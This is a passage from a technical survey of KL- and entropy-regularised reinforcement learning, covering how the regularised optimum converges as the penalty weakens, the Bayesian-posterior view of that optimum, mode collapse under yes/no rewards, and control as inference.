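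The polynomial factors disappear once β is small enough. The theorem shows that V\* − V^{π_t} itself decays exponentially, so its integral over t is finite, and using this in place of c/t leaves only a constant. That constant has a simple form. Let D\*(s) be the smallest accumulated divergence that an optimal policy can have from state s. As β → 0, V_β(s) equals V\*(s) − βD\*(s) up to an exponentially small error, and so

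$$\pi_\beta(a|s)\;\approx\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\;e^{\,D^*(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D^*(s')]}\;e^{-\Delta_a(s)/\beta}.$$

In the three-action example with the uniform reference, D\* is log 3 before the decision and 0 after it. At β = 0.01, the formula gives B a probability of e^{−10} and a loss of 0.0000045, which matches the exact figure. The shortfall in soft value was much larger than the return loss because it equals βD\*(s), which is linear in β however fast the return loss falls.

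The constant C₁ in the lower bound stays away from zero if runs can start in any state, or more generally if the limiting optimal policy visits a state with the smallest gap. Suppose instead that a wrong first move has a gap of 1, and that the agent faces a second choice, with a gap of 0.1, only after making that mistake. Then Δ is 0.1, but π_β reaches the second choice with a probability proportional to e^{−1/β}, and the loss shrinks at that faster rate. For small β, the rate therefore depends on the gaps in states the limiting policy visits.

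The exponential rate also depends on the regulariser. Müller and Cayci extend their analysis to penalties that sum a convex function h(π(a|s)) over actions, with h″(x) = x^{−σ}. Shannon entropy has σ = 1. For σ > 1, they find that the loss shrinks like β^{1/(σ−1)}, again with matching upper and lower bounds. A logarithmic barrier, −log π(a|s), has σ = 2, so the loss is linear in β even on a fixed task. With Tsallis entropy of index ½, the loss is proportional to β². In a two-armed bandit, the regularised optimum gives the worse arm a probability p at which the marginal penalty for lowering p further equals the gap Δ. Under Shannon entropy this marginal penalty grows like β log(1/p), so p is about e^{−Δ/β}. Under the other two regularisers it grows like β times a power of 1/p, so p scales as a power of β/Δ. For σ < 1 the marginal penalty stays finite as p approaches 0, which leads to sparse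 policies like those of Lee and colleagues.

### Where the fast regime begins

Exponential convergence under an entropy term is an older result from linear programming, which minimises a linear cost over a region bounded by flat faces. A finite reinforcement-learning task has this form when written in terms of ν(s,a), the discounted frequency with which a policy visits state s and takes action a. The return is linear in ν, and the achievable frequencies form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

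Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, credits Fang with starting the study of the entropic penalty in 1992, and Cominetti and San Martín with proving in 1994 that the penalised solution approaches the true one exponentially fast. Their proof was asymptotic and did not show how small the penalty had to be. Weed supplies explicit constants. For a bounded region with largest coordinate sum R₁, entropy range R_H and a cost gap Δ between the best corners and the next best, he shows that

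$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\Delta\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\beta R_1}+\frac{R_1+R_H}{R_1}\right)\qquad\text{if}\quad\beta\le\frac{\Delta}{R_1+R_H}.$$

For a single decision among K arms with a uniform reference, R₁ = 1 and R_H = log K. The loss is then at most eKΔe^{−Δ/β} once β is below Δ/(1 + log K).

The proof starts from the same comparison as the linear bound but keeps the term that the linear bound throws away. Suppose one arm is best and π_β puts total probability ρ on the others. Its loss is at least Δρ. By the comparison argument, the loss is also at most β times the entropy of π_β, since the optimal policy has none. That entropy is at most h(ρ) + ρ log K, where h(ρ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. Because h(ρ) ≤ ρ(1 + log(1/ρ)), dividing by βρ gives

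$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\;\le\;1+\log\frac1\rho+\log K,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\rho\;\le\;eK\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

A nearly optimal policy has little entropy left to gain from its mistakes, so the linear bound tightens itself.

The loss hardly falls until β drops below the threshold. Weed tests his bound on a rescaled version of the bandit with equal inferior arms and finds that, below the threshold, the true loss is at least a ninth of the bound. With a million arms, π_β picks the best one less than 1% of the time until β falls below about Δ/9.2. The rule that the fast regime begins once β is below Δ is therefore right for two arms, but with many arms β must be well below Δ.

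Long tasks can push the threshold much lower. In the lock with a code of 100 binary digits, any wrong code earns Δ less than the correct one, as the wrong arm does in the two-armed bandit. At β = Δ/10 the bandit policy errs about once in 22,000 tries, but the lock policy almost never opens the lock, because there are about 2¹⁰⁰ wrong codes, each e^{−10} times as likely as the correct one. The correct code becomes more likely than not only when β falls below about Δ/69, and by Δ/80 the failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. Müller and Cayci's proof gives a similar threshold in general if the integral starts at t = c/Δ instead of t = 1. The factor multiplying the loss then becomes (eΔ/(cβ))^c e^{−Δ/β}, which starts to fall once β drops below Δ/c. Low coverage has the same effect as a large number of alternatives. With probability p on the optimal actions of a single decision, the fast regime begins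 near Δ/log(1/p).

Constraints can also keep the loss from vanishing until the penalty is very weak. Weed considers the assignment problem, which matches n workers to n jobs at the lowest total cost. In his example, every suboptimal matching costs at least 1 more than the best, but the expected excess cost falls below 0.1 only if β < 1/(n log 9), or about 0.00046 for a thousand workers. He had hoped that a β independent of n, up to logarithmic factors, might suffice, because recent algorithms could then have solved the problem in nearly linear time.

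The loss can still be estimated well when the gap is very small, if the nearly optimal corners lose little reward. Weed shows that the bound still holds if we treat every corner within τ of the optimum as optimal, use the gap to the next-best corner in the exponential, and add τ. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.9999 and 0, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1. The true gap is 0.0001, so the fast bound does not apply directly, and the linear bound gives 0.11. Treating the first two actions as equally good gives a bound of 0.0005, compared with an actual loss of 0.00007.

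Weed's bound becomes weaker when applied to reinforcement learning. His gap is the difference in objective value between corners, which in a sequential task is the difference in return between whole deterministic policies. If those policies differ only in a state that accounts for a thousandth of the discounted visits, this gap is a thousandth of the action gap, and the rate in the exponent shrinks by the same factor. Müller and Cayci's exponent does not shrink this way, because the KL penalty in each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. Rare visits therefore scale down the reward at stake and the penalty together.

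### Which optimal policy the limit selects

When several policies are optimal, π_β converges to the one nearest the reference as β falls to zero. Let π′ be any optimal policy. Since π_β maximises J − βD and J(π_β) cannot exceed J(π′), its divergence from the reference, D(π_β), cannot exceed D(π′). The limit satisfies the same bound and is itself optimal, so no optimal policy is closer to the reference. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove the same result for finite tasks in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, provided at least one optimal policy has finite divergence. The nearest optimal policy is unique because the divergence is strictly convex in the state-action frequencies.

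For a uniform reference with a fixed number of actions, this is the optimal policy with the highest discounted entropy over the whole run. Müller and Cayci call it the maximum-entropy optimal policy, but in one theorem they describe it as uniform over the optimal actions in each state, which is not true in general. Jhaveri and colleagues ran soft Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the soft values from experience, on a task with three states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a uniform reference. As they lowered β, the learned policy in one state collapsed onto one of two equally good actions.

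The exact limit never drops an optimal action that the reference covers, but it can give that action a probability too small to notice. Setting Δ_a to zero in the small-β formula above gives the limiting odds between two optimal actions: the reference odds times e raised to γ times the difference in later divergence. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are two optimal first moves. After one, both actions remain optimal forever, and after the other, only one of the two ever is. The later divergences are 0 and log 2/(1 − γ), so the limiting odds are 2⁹, or 512 to 1, in favour of the first of these moves. The policy therefore has little variety at the first step, because taking the other move more often would reduce its variety at every later step.

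Jhaveri and colleagues propose the temperature decoupling gambit to avoid this. It computes soft values at one penalty strength, σ, and then uses them in the exponential formula at a larger one, β, with σ/β going to zero. They used σ = β² in their experiments. The resulting policy converges to the reference restricted to the optimal actions of each state, so with a uniform reference the limit chooses uniformly among those actions. The policy is not optimal for the regularised objective at any positive β, but its task return still converges to the optimum.

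The choice doesn't add to the loss, but it can change how much returns vary. In another of their examples, one action always returns 2 and another returns 0 or 4 with equal probability. Every mixture of the two has the optimal expected return, but some are riskier than others.

### Continuous actions

If actions are continuous and the return changes smoothly with them, some suboptimal actions have returns arbitrarily close to the optimum. The action gap is therefore zero, and the exponential rate does not apply.

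The simplest case can be solved exactly. Let the reward for a d-dimensional action fall off quadratically from its maximum at a\*:

$$r(a)=r(a^*)-\tfrac12\,(a-a^*)^{\top}M\,(a-a^*),$$

where the matrix M describes the curvature and every direction curves downwards. With an entropy bonus, π_β is proportional to e^{r(a)/β}. This is a Gaussian centred on a\* with covariance βM⁻¹, and its expected loss is

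$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(M\cdot\beta M^{-1}\big)=\frac{d\beta}{2}.$$

The curvature of the peak does not affect the loss. Around a flatter peak, the policy spreads out more but loses less reward at any given distance from the peak, and the two effects offset each other exactly. The loss is proportional to β, and each extra dimension adds β/2.

A KL penalty toward a Gaussian reference gives nearly the same answer. In one dimension, let the reward have curvature κ and let the reference have variance v and a mean that misses a\* by δ. The loss is

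$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\left[\frac{v}{1+\kappa v/\beta}+\frac{\delta^2}{(1+\kappa v/\beta)^2}\right].$$

For small β, the loss is β/2 plus about δ²β²/(2κv²). A badly centred reference matters at large β, but as β falls, its contribution to the loss shrinks faster than that of the policy's remaining randomness.

Peaks of other shapes change the factor ½, but the loss stays linear in β. If the reward falls off as distance to the power q, the loss is dβ/q. This is twice as large for a sharp cone (q = 1) as for a quadratic peak (q = 2), and half as large for a flatter peak with q = 4 as for the quadratic. If the best torque is at a motor's limit and the reward falls in proportion to the distance below it, the loss is β.

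On a grid of actions, the loss behaves as in the continuous case when β is large enough and as in the finite case when β is small. Suppose the reward is quadratic in one dimension with curvature 1, the reference is uniform on a wide grid of spacing 0.1, and a\* is a grid point. The action gap is then 0.005. At β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 the loss is β/2 to high accuracy, as it would be with continuous actions. At β = 0.001 it is 0.000066, well below the β/2 value of 0.0005, and at β = 0.0005 it is about 0.00000045. Halving the spacing divides the gap by four, so the exponential regime starts at a smaller β on a finer grid.

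Weed mentions that, for linear programs, the linear rate is similarly tight in an infinite-dimensional version of the problem. He attributes the fast rate in finite dimensions to the gap.

The quadratic calculation extends to sequential tasks with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the standard test case of control theory. Suppose each new state is a linear function of the old state and the action, plus noise, and the reward is quadratic in both. Classical theory gives the optimal action as a linear function Ks of the state, and

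$$Q^*(s,a)=V^*(s)-\tfrac12\,(a-Ks)^{\top}M\,(a-Ks),$$

with the same M in every state. M includes the effect of an action on all later costs. An entropy bonus shifts the soft value by the same constant everywhere, because the Gaussian integral over actions depends only on M and β. The comparison between actions does not change, so π_β draws its action from a Gaussian with mean Ks and covariance βM⁻¹. It keeps the optimal controller and adds noise around it. By the identity that expresses the loss as a sum of Δ_a(s), each step contributes dβ/2 and

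$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)=\frac{d\beta}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

In continuous time with discount rate ρ and a bonus paid per unit of time, the same argument gives a loss of dβ/(2ρ). The loss does not depend on the dynamics or the cost matrices. A robot with six motors, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 loses 30 units of return because its actions are random, and reducing that loss to 0.3 requires β = 0.001. Executing the mean action Ks instead of sampling would remove the loss in this case, because the mean is already optimal.

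For more general continuous problems, the bound βD(π\*) is usually infinite. Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024) point this out in *Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space* for a noisy system that an agent controls until the system's state leaves a bounded region. They prove that the regularised optimal value still converges to the true optimal value as β → 0, if the reference explores enough of the action space.

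The regularised value converges slightly more slowly than the return. For one quadratic peak of curvature κ and a uniform reference on the interval from −1 to 1, the shortfall in soft value is about (β/2) log(2κ/(πβ)), where π is the number 3.14. At κ = 1 and β = 0.001, this shortfall is 0.0032, while the return loss is 0.0005. The extra logarithm comes from the KL penalty for concentrating the policy around one point when the reference is spread out. Sethi and colleagues also find a logarithmic factor in the learning rates they derive for general action spaces, but not in those for finite ones.

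The loss may not vanish if the reward is discontinuous. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of a single decision on the interval from 0 to 1, where the action ½ earns 1 and every other action earns 0. A uniform reference gives ½ zero probability, so every policy with finite divergence from it earns 0 and the loss is 1 at every β. They show that, in general, the soft values converge to the best return available when ignoring sets of actions that have zero probability under the reference. This equals the true optimum if Q\* is continuous in the action and the reference covers the whole action space. Even if the values converge to the optimum, the policies may not converge. The exponential formula divides the values by β, so errors in Q_β that shrink only in proportion to β can keep changing which of several optimal actions the policy favours.

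## The regularised optimum as a Bayesian posterior

In the bounds and rates above, π_β is an approximation to π\* that improves as β falls. It is also the exact solution to a different problem, which some researchers consider the better one to solve.

For a single decision, the link is the identity from the earlier one-step proof:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta).$$

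Since log Z does not depend on π, ranking policies by the regularised objective is the same as ranking them by their closeness to π_β, even within a restricted set of policies, such as those a particular network can represent. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommends thinking of KL-regularised training primarily as matching a target distribution and only secondarily as maximising reward.

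Setting π = π\* also turns the earlier comparison bound into an equality:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)=\beta\,\big[D(\pi^*)-D(\pi_\beta)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\beta).$$

For the three actions with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.058 − 0.031 = 0.027, which is the loss.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose someone draws actions from the reference and keeps each draw with probability e^{(r(a) − r_max)/β}, where r_max is the highest reward. The draws that remain follow π_β exactly. In Bayesian terms, π_ref is the prior, the chance of keeping a draw is the likelihood, and π_β is the posterior given that the draw survived. (Subtracting r_max keeps the likelihood at or below 1 and cancels when we normalise.)

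With the reference that picks A 1% of the time, and again with β = 0.1, about 100 of 10,000 draws are A, and all of them survive. About 1,821 of the 4,950 draws of B survive, and on average 0.2 of the 4,950 draws of C. So A makes up 5.2% of the survivors, as in the earlier table. The shortfall in soft value is β log(1/f), where f is the fraction of draws that survive. Optimal actions always survive, so f is at least p, and the shortfall is therefore at most β log(1/p), which is the coverage bound.

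The penalty strength β sets how much weight the evidence gets. The likelihood at β = 0.1 is the likelihood at β = 1 raised to the tenth power, as if the same evidence had been observed ten times independently. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the observation as certain.

Sometimes the likelihood is the probability of a real event. If r(a) is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds response a polite, then at β = 1 the regularised optimum is the distribution of the reference's responses given that the reader found them polite. For most rewards there is no such event, and the Bayesian reading does not determine β. It also does not restrict the target much, because any distribution q that covers the same actions as the reference is the posterior for the reward β log(q/π_ref).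 *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to make the regularised optimum equal a chosen mixture of Gaussians. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often.

### The identity over many steps

O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, proves the many-step form of this identity, mentioned earlier, for discounted tasks with an entropy bonus. Let μ^π(s) be the share of its discounted time that policy π spends in state s. Then

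$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu^\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot|s))\big]=\frac{1-\gamma}{\beta}\,\big[J_\beta(\pi_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi)\big].$$

The same argument covers a KL penalty. In each state, the one-step identity holds with Q_β in place of the reward. An agent that follows π for one step and π_β from then on therefore falls short of V_β(s) by β KL(π(·|s)‖π_β(·|s)). Following π for a second step adds the same kind of shortfall at the next state, discounted by γ. Summing these shortfalls over all steps gives the identity.

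Differences between a learner's policy π and π_β lower the regularised objective only in states that π visits. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an average divergence of 0.01 per visited state corresponds to a shortfall of 0.1 in the regularised objective.

O'Donoghue's theorem also covers other smooth, strictly convex regularisers, with the Bregman divergence in place of the KL divergence. The Bregman divergence measures how far the regulariser at one policy lies above its tangent at the other. It equals the shortfall if π_β gives every action positive probability. For sparse policies, it can be smaller than the shortfall but never larger. With the Tsallis bonus and α = 0.1, the optimum in the three-action example always picks A. A policy that always picks C falls short by 1, but its Bregman divergence from the optimum is only 0.1, so in such cases a small divergence does not imply a small shortfall.

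*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives a version for whole paths, which also covers policies that remember the past. It treats discounting as a probability 1 − γ of stopping after each step. The regularised shortfall is then β times the KL divergence from the learner's path distribution to that of π_β.

### Whether the departure is an error

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that π_β is the right target for a language model and that plain reward maximisation is the wrong objective. If one response has the highest reward, the task optimum gives that response every time. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from poor exploration and a flawed reward, because fixing those problems would not prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences exactly,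 they write, we would not want a model that produces only its single best response.

On this view, the KL penalty turns the problem into updating the pretrained model on the evidence in the reward. Training is then variational inference, which fits the closest available distribution to a posterior that may be impossible to represent exactly. The regularised objective divided by β is a lower bound on the log evidence, log Z, and the bound is tight only at π_β. The posterior can therefore be chosen separately from the method for approximating it. One could, for instance, sample from the pretrained model and discard unacceptable responses, without any training.

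Korbak and colleagues also offer what they call a double dissociation. Reward maximisation without a divergence term degenerates, while generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as KL-regularised training. They conclude that KL-regularised training succeeds because it matches distributions, not because it maximises reward.

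The opposing position is that the task return is the goal and the penalty is only a means to reach it. Someone who asks one question and wants the best answer gains nothing from a random draw among answers of unequal quality. If variety matters, the reward should include it. For example, ten attempts at a proof, where one has to succeed, can count as a single action whose reward falls when the attempts repeat each other. The reference policy's variety reflects its training text, and there is no general reason to expect it to suit the task. A penalty may still help exploration and stability during training, but on this view any return lost to it at the end is an error.

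Expected reward is linear in the policy, so for any reward function, a policy that always gives one best response maximises it. A preference for a varied distribution therefore cannot be written as a reward for individual responses. In rejecting a model that gives only the best response, Korbak and colleagues are claiming that people's preferences concern the distribution as a whole. Their opponents can accept this and still ask why the pretrained model should define the right distribution.

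The two positions have different targets, so they judge the same policy differently. With the reference that picks A 1% of the time and β = 0.1, π_β picks B about 95% of the time and its return is 0.095 below the optimum, which counts as error if the goal is to maximise return. If the goal is to match the posterior, π_β has no error, and the policy that always picks A falls short by β KL(π\*‖π_β), or 0.296. The identity holds on both readings, so it does not determine which target to adopt.

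The evidence Korbak and colleagues cite does not settle whether this posterior is the right goal. They list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which reward maximisation made text less fluent and less varied. At least part of that damage probably came from what the rewards left out, since a reward that measured the whole task would not rise while the text became less fluent. The double dissociation shows that matching a distribution is enough to avoid degeneration, but not that users want this particular posterior. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that for a translation or a summary one might care only about the single best output, but add that a full distribution lets a model express uncertainty and that combining several samples often beats the single most likely one. They also admit that the Bayesian view currently gives little guidance on settings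 such as β, which is awkward if β is part of the definition of the goal.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes the collapse to the expected-return objective, but proposes a different target. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the three-action example, that policy picks A 53% of the time and B 47%, for a loss of 0.047. Adding a KL penalty interpolates between this target and the reference policy.

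### Yes/no rewards

The disagreement narrows when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, as in mathematics with checkable answers. Let p be the reference's success rate. All correct responses gain the same factor e^{1/β}, so the regularised optimum succeeds with probability

$$q=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

and its return loss is 1 − q. In log-odds the formula is simpler still:

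$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac1\beta.$$

| Reference success rate p | β | Success rate of π_β | Return loss | Coverage bound, β log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.7% | 0.973 | 4.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.400 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.0045 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | over 99.99% | 0.0000000014 | 0.18 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0.999997 | 13.8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.99985 | 2.8 |
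| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.978 | 1.38 |
| 0.000001 | 0.04 | over 99.99% | 0.000014 | 0.55 |

At p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.0045 and the general bound is 0.46, about a hundred times larger. The reward gap between right and wrong answers is ten times β, so this case is well inside the exponential regime. The bound is much closer to the loss at intermediate values of β. A yes/no reward makes all wrong answers equally bad, which is the worst case from the earlier bandit, and for p = 0.01 the loss reaches the exact worst-case value of 2.63β at β ≈ 0.275.

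Because the effect of β depends so strongly on p, Dymetman proposes choosing a target success rate and working out β from it. By the log-odds formula, 1/β is the target's log-odds minus the reference's. A 99% success rate needs β = 0.109 if the reference succeeds once in a hundred tries, and β = 0.054 if it succeeds once in a million. A ten-thousandfold drop in the reference's success rate therefore only halves the required β. But using a single β for problems of varying difficulty can leave some nearly solved and others with a success rate still near zero, as the two rows for β = 0.1 show.

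π_β does not change which correct answers the reference favours. It is a mixture of two fixed distributions at every β:

$$\pi_\beta=q\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,\text{success})+(1-q)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,\text{failure}).$$

As β → 0, q tends to 1 and π_β tends to the reference conditioned on success. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because sampling from the reference until a response passes the check produces this distribution. Without the penalty, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the full reward, whether it always gives the same one or uses them all. Of these policies, the filtered model is closest to the reference, in line with the general result for small β.

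The mixture also shows how π_β converges to the filtered model as β goes to zero. The total variation distance between them is 1 − q, which equals the return loss, and KL(filtered‖π_β) is log(1/q). Both go to zero. But KL(π_β‖filtered) is infinite at every positive β, because π_β gives wrong answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none. An ordinary language model also gives wrong answers some probability, so one cannot train it by minimising KL(model‖filtered), though one can minimise KL(filtered‖model).

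For this kind of reward, the limit of the Bayesian posterior is a task optimum. The remaining disagreement is about variety among correct answers.

### Equal rewards and lost variety

Two responses with the same reward have the same probability ratio under π_β as under the reference, however weak the penalty β is. If the reference generates one correct proof 99 times as often as another with the same reward, so does π_β.

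*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from such ratios that the optimum of the usual objective itself has little variety. The paper finds that weak penalties and equal verifiable rewards, both common in practice, tend to produce targets with a single peak. When rewards differ, a small penalty exaggerates the difference. At β = 0.001, a lead of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds by e^{10}, or about 22,000. When rewards are equal, the odds under the target are the same as under the reference. A policy with little variety may therefore be the correct solution to the objective and not the result of a fault in the training algorithm.

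With yes/no rewards, the exact optimum π_β is as varied among correct answers as the reference, so "collapse" is a strong word for it. If a trained model is less varied than that, the cause must be something other than the optimum itself. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute this to the direction of the divergence. KL(π‖π_β) penalises a policy heavily for producing what the target rarely produces, but only mildly for leaving out part of what the target covers, so an imperfect policy tends to concentrate on some of the target's peaks.

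Dymetman, a co-author of that paper, works out how this happens when the network cannot represent the target. The regularised objectives of any two policies differ by the difference in their success rates minus β times the difference in their divergences from the reference. As β falls, the success rates increasingly determine which policy has the higher objective. In his example, which has three correct and two wrong responses, one policy is close to the filtered model and succeeds 93% of the time. Another succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Using his probabilities, we can calculate that the concentrated policy has the higher objective once β drops below about 0.064. That policy is the better choice for someone who wants only correct answers, but it is further from the posterior, so weakening the penalty is counterproductive for someone who wants the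 posterior.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims instead that KL and entropy regularisation prevent mode collapse. Its proof shows that the regularised optimum gives every action a positive probability if the reference does. That is correct, but the probability can be negligible. At β = 0.01, action C's probability was below 10⁻⁴³.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Two responses get equal probability under π_β when the difference in their rewards offsets the difference in β log π_ref. Their method, described on the paper's project page, picks a good response that the reference favours as an anchor and raises the rewards of other good responses until they are as likely as the anchor under π_β. For the proof that is 99 times rarer, the increase at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 99, or 0.46. With yes/no rewards, raising the rewards of correct answers can only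 increase the success rate. With graded rewards, it can reduce return. If A and B both count as good in the three-action example, the method aims to pick each about half the time, and the loss stays near 0.05 however small β becomes.

### How reward rises as the penalty weakens

For a single decision, the reward of π_β increases with 1/β at a rate equal to its own variance. Write t = 1/β as before. By the earlier equation for the path of regularised optima, log π_t(a) changes at a rate equal to the advantage of a, which for a single decision is r(a) minus the expected reward. Therefore

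$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]=\sum_a\pi_t(a)\,\big(r(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]\big)\,r(a)=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(r).$$

Variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the return of the exact optimum. If the reference covers an optimal action, the loss at a given β is the area under the variance curve from 1/β to infinity. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, so π_β can improve on the reference by at most 1/(4β), which is 0.025 at β = 10.

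With a yes/no reward, the variance is q(1 − q), where q is the success rate, and q follows a logistic curve in 1/β. The curve rises very slowly while success is rare, because almost every response earns 0 and the variance is small, and it is steepest at q = ½. If the reference policy succeeds once in a million tries, the success rate rises from 1% to 99% as β falls from 0.108 to 0.054. Someone who tried only β = 1 and β = 0.2 could easily conclude that weakening the penalty does not help.

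The identity also bears on a gap that Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that reward during training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and say that the Bayesian view has yet to explain it. Differentiating the divergence D(π_t) in the same way gives t times the variance. Near the reference, where the variance is close to its initial value σ², the reward has therefore risen by tσ² and the divergence by t²σ²/2, so that

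$$\text{gain in reward}\;\approx\;\sigma\sqrt{2D}.$$

This is exact at every β if the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy. However, it describes a path of exact posteriors, and a training run might not stay on that path.

Over many steps, the same path equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}J(\pi_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\sum_k\gamma^k A^{\pi_t}(s_k,a_k)^2\Big].$$

In a deterministic task without discounting, this sum is the variance of the total return, just as for a single decision. If the environment is random, the return also varies by chance, but the sum excludes this variation because the agent can turn only the variation from its own choices into a higher return.

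### Control as inference

Bayes' rule can also be applied to a whole run, an approach known as control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, presents it and connects it to earlier work by Todorov, Kappen, Ziebart and others. He adds a binary variable at each time step, which equals 1 with probability e^{r/β} after the rewards are shifted by a constant so that none is positive. He then infers which actions the agent likely took, given that all these variables equal 1. The posterior probability of a run is proportional to its probability under the reference times e^{R/β}, where R is the total reward.

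One can compute the posterior backwards from the last step by finding, for each state, the probability that every remaining variable equals 1 if the reference policy chooses the actions. In a deterministic environment, β times the logarithm of this probability is the soft value, and the inferred policy is π_β.

With random transitions the calculation gives something else. The backward step becomes

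$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')/\beta}\big],$$

whereas the soft Bellman equation has the plain average of V(s′). A single very good outcome can dominate the exponential average even if it is unlikely. Conditioning on success changes the inferred transitions along with the actions, so the policy is planned for an environment that cooperates. Levine describes the result as risk-seeking.

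Suppose a safe option pays 0.6, and a lottery ticket pays 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The reference policy picks each half the time.

| β | π_β: chance of the safe option | π_β: return | Naive conditioning: chance of the safe option | Naive conditioning: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.411 | 61% | 0.404 |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.597 | 15% | 0.177 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 0.600 | below 0.01% | 0.100 |

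At β = 0.1, the policy from naive conditioning buys the ticket 85% of the time, and its posterior gives a purchased ticket a 99.96% chance of winning. As the penalty weakens, this policy's loss rises towards 0.5, the worst possible, whereas the loss of π_β tends to zero.

A yes/no reward produces a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose two actions succeed 60% and 50% of the time and the reference picks each equally often. Conditioning on success then gives the better action a probability of about 55%, whereas π_β gives it a probability that tends to 100% as β → 0. The earlier result that π_β tends to the reference conditioned on success therefore requires that the response alone determines the reward. It can fail for a model that calls tools with random outputs.

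Levine corrects this by fixing the starting-state distribution and transition probabilities at their true values, so that only the policy can vary. The policy is then chosen to minimise the KL divergence from the resulting distribution over runs to the naive posterior. The transition terms cancel, leaving the regularised objective, and the soft Bellman equation again takes a plain average over next states. In a random environment, π_β is therefore the best approximation to the posterior over runs that an agent can reach by choosing its actions. Within each state, π_β is still an exact posterior over actions, with e^{Q_β/β} as the likelihood.

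This correction takes the transition probabilities as known. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that a learning agent usually does not know them, and that the "posterior" in this framework is not the probability, given the agent's data, that an action is optimal. In the three-action example, A is certainly the best action, yet π_β with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference picks B 27% of the time.

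The simplest test used by O'Donoghue and colleagues has N actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and all but the second of the others give slightly less than 1. The second gives the same reward every time, but the agent doesn't know at the start whether it is +2 or −2, which are equally likely. A sensible agent tries the second action once to find out, and on average loses 1.5 in reward compared with an agent that knew from the start. Soft Q-learning uses the average estimate of the second action's reward, which is 0, so it almost never tries that action. With 100 actions and β = 0.1, it would do so about once in two million attempts. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that its total loss grows in proportion to N even at the best temperature, and typically exponentially at others.

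O'Donoghue and colleagues repair the framework with K-learning, which replaces the average estimate of an action's value with β log E[e^{Q/β}], where the expectation is over what the agent believes about the environment. The same exponential average made the lottery ticket look attractive, which was a mistake because the next ticket is no more likely to win than the last. It is useful when the agent doesn't yet know whether an action is good, because one try shows this and the agent can use what it learned in every later run. On the N-action test, K-learning loses at most about 2.2. On DeepSea, a grid where the agent reaches the reward only by moving right at every step, K-learning kept pace with Thompson sampling, an established exploration method, as the grid grew, while soft Q-learning did not. They accept that algorithms based on the unmodified framework often perform very well where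 exploration is not the bottleneck.

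## Convergence proofs for weakening penalties and moving references

The bounds so far describe π_β, but a learner that stops after a limited number of steps has not reached π_β. A larger β brings the learner close to π_β sooner but makes π_β worse at the task. Most proofs about this trade-off concern natural policy gradient with exact values, meaning that each update uses the true value of every action, even those the policy almost never takes.

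### A fixed β and a limited number of steps

For a single decision, one natural-gradient step of size η on the regularised objective gives

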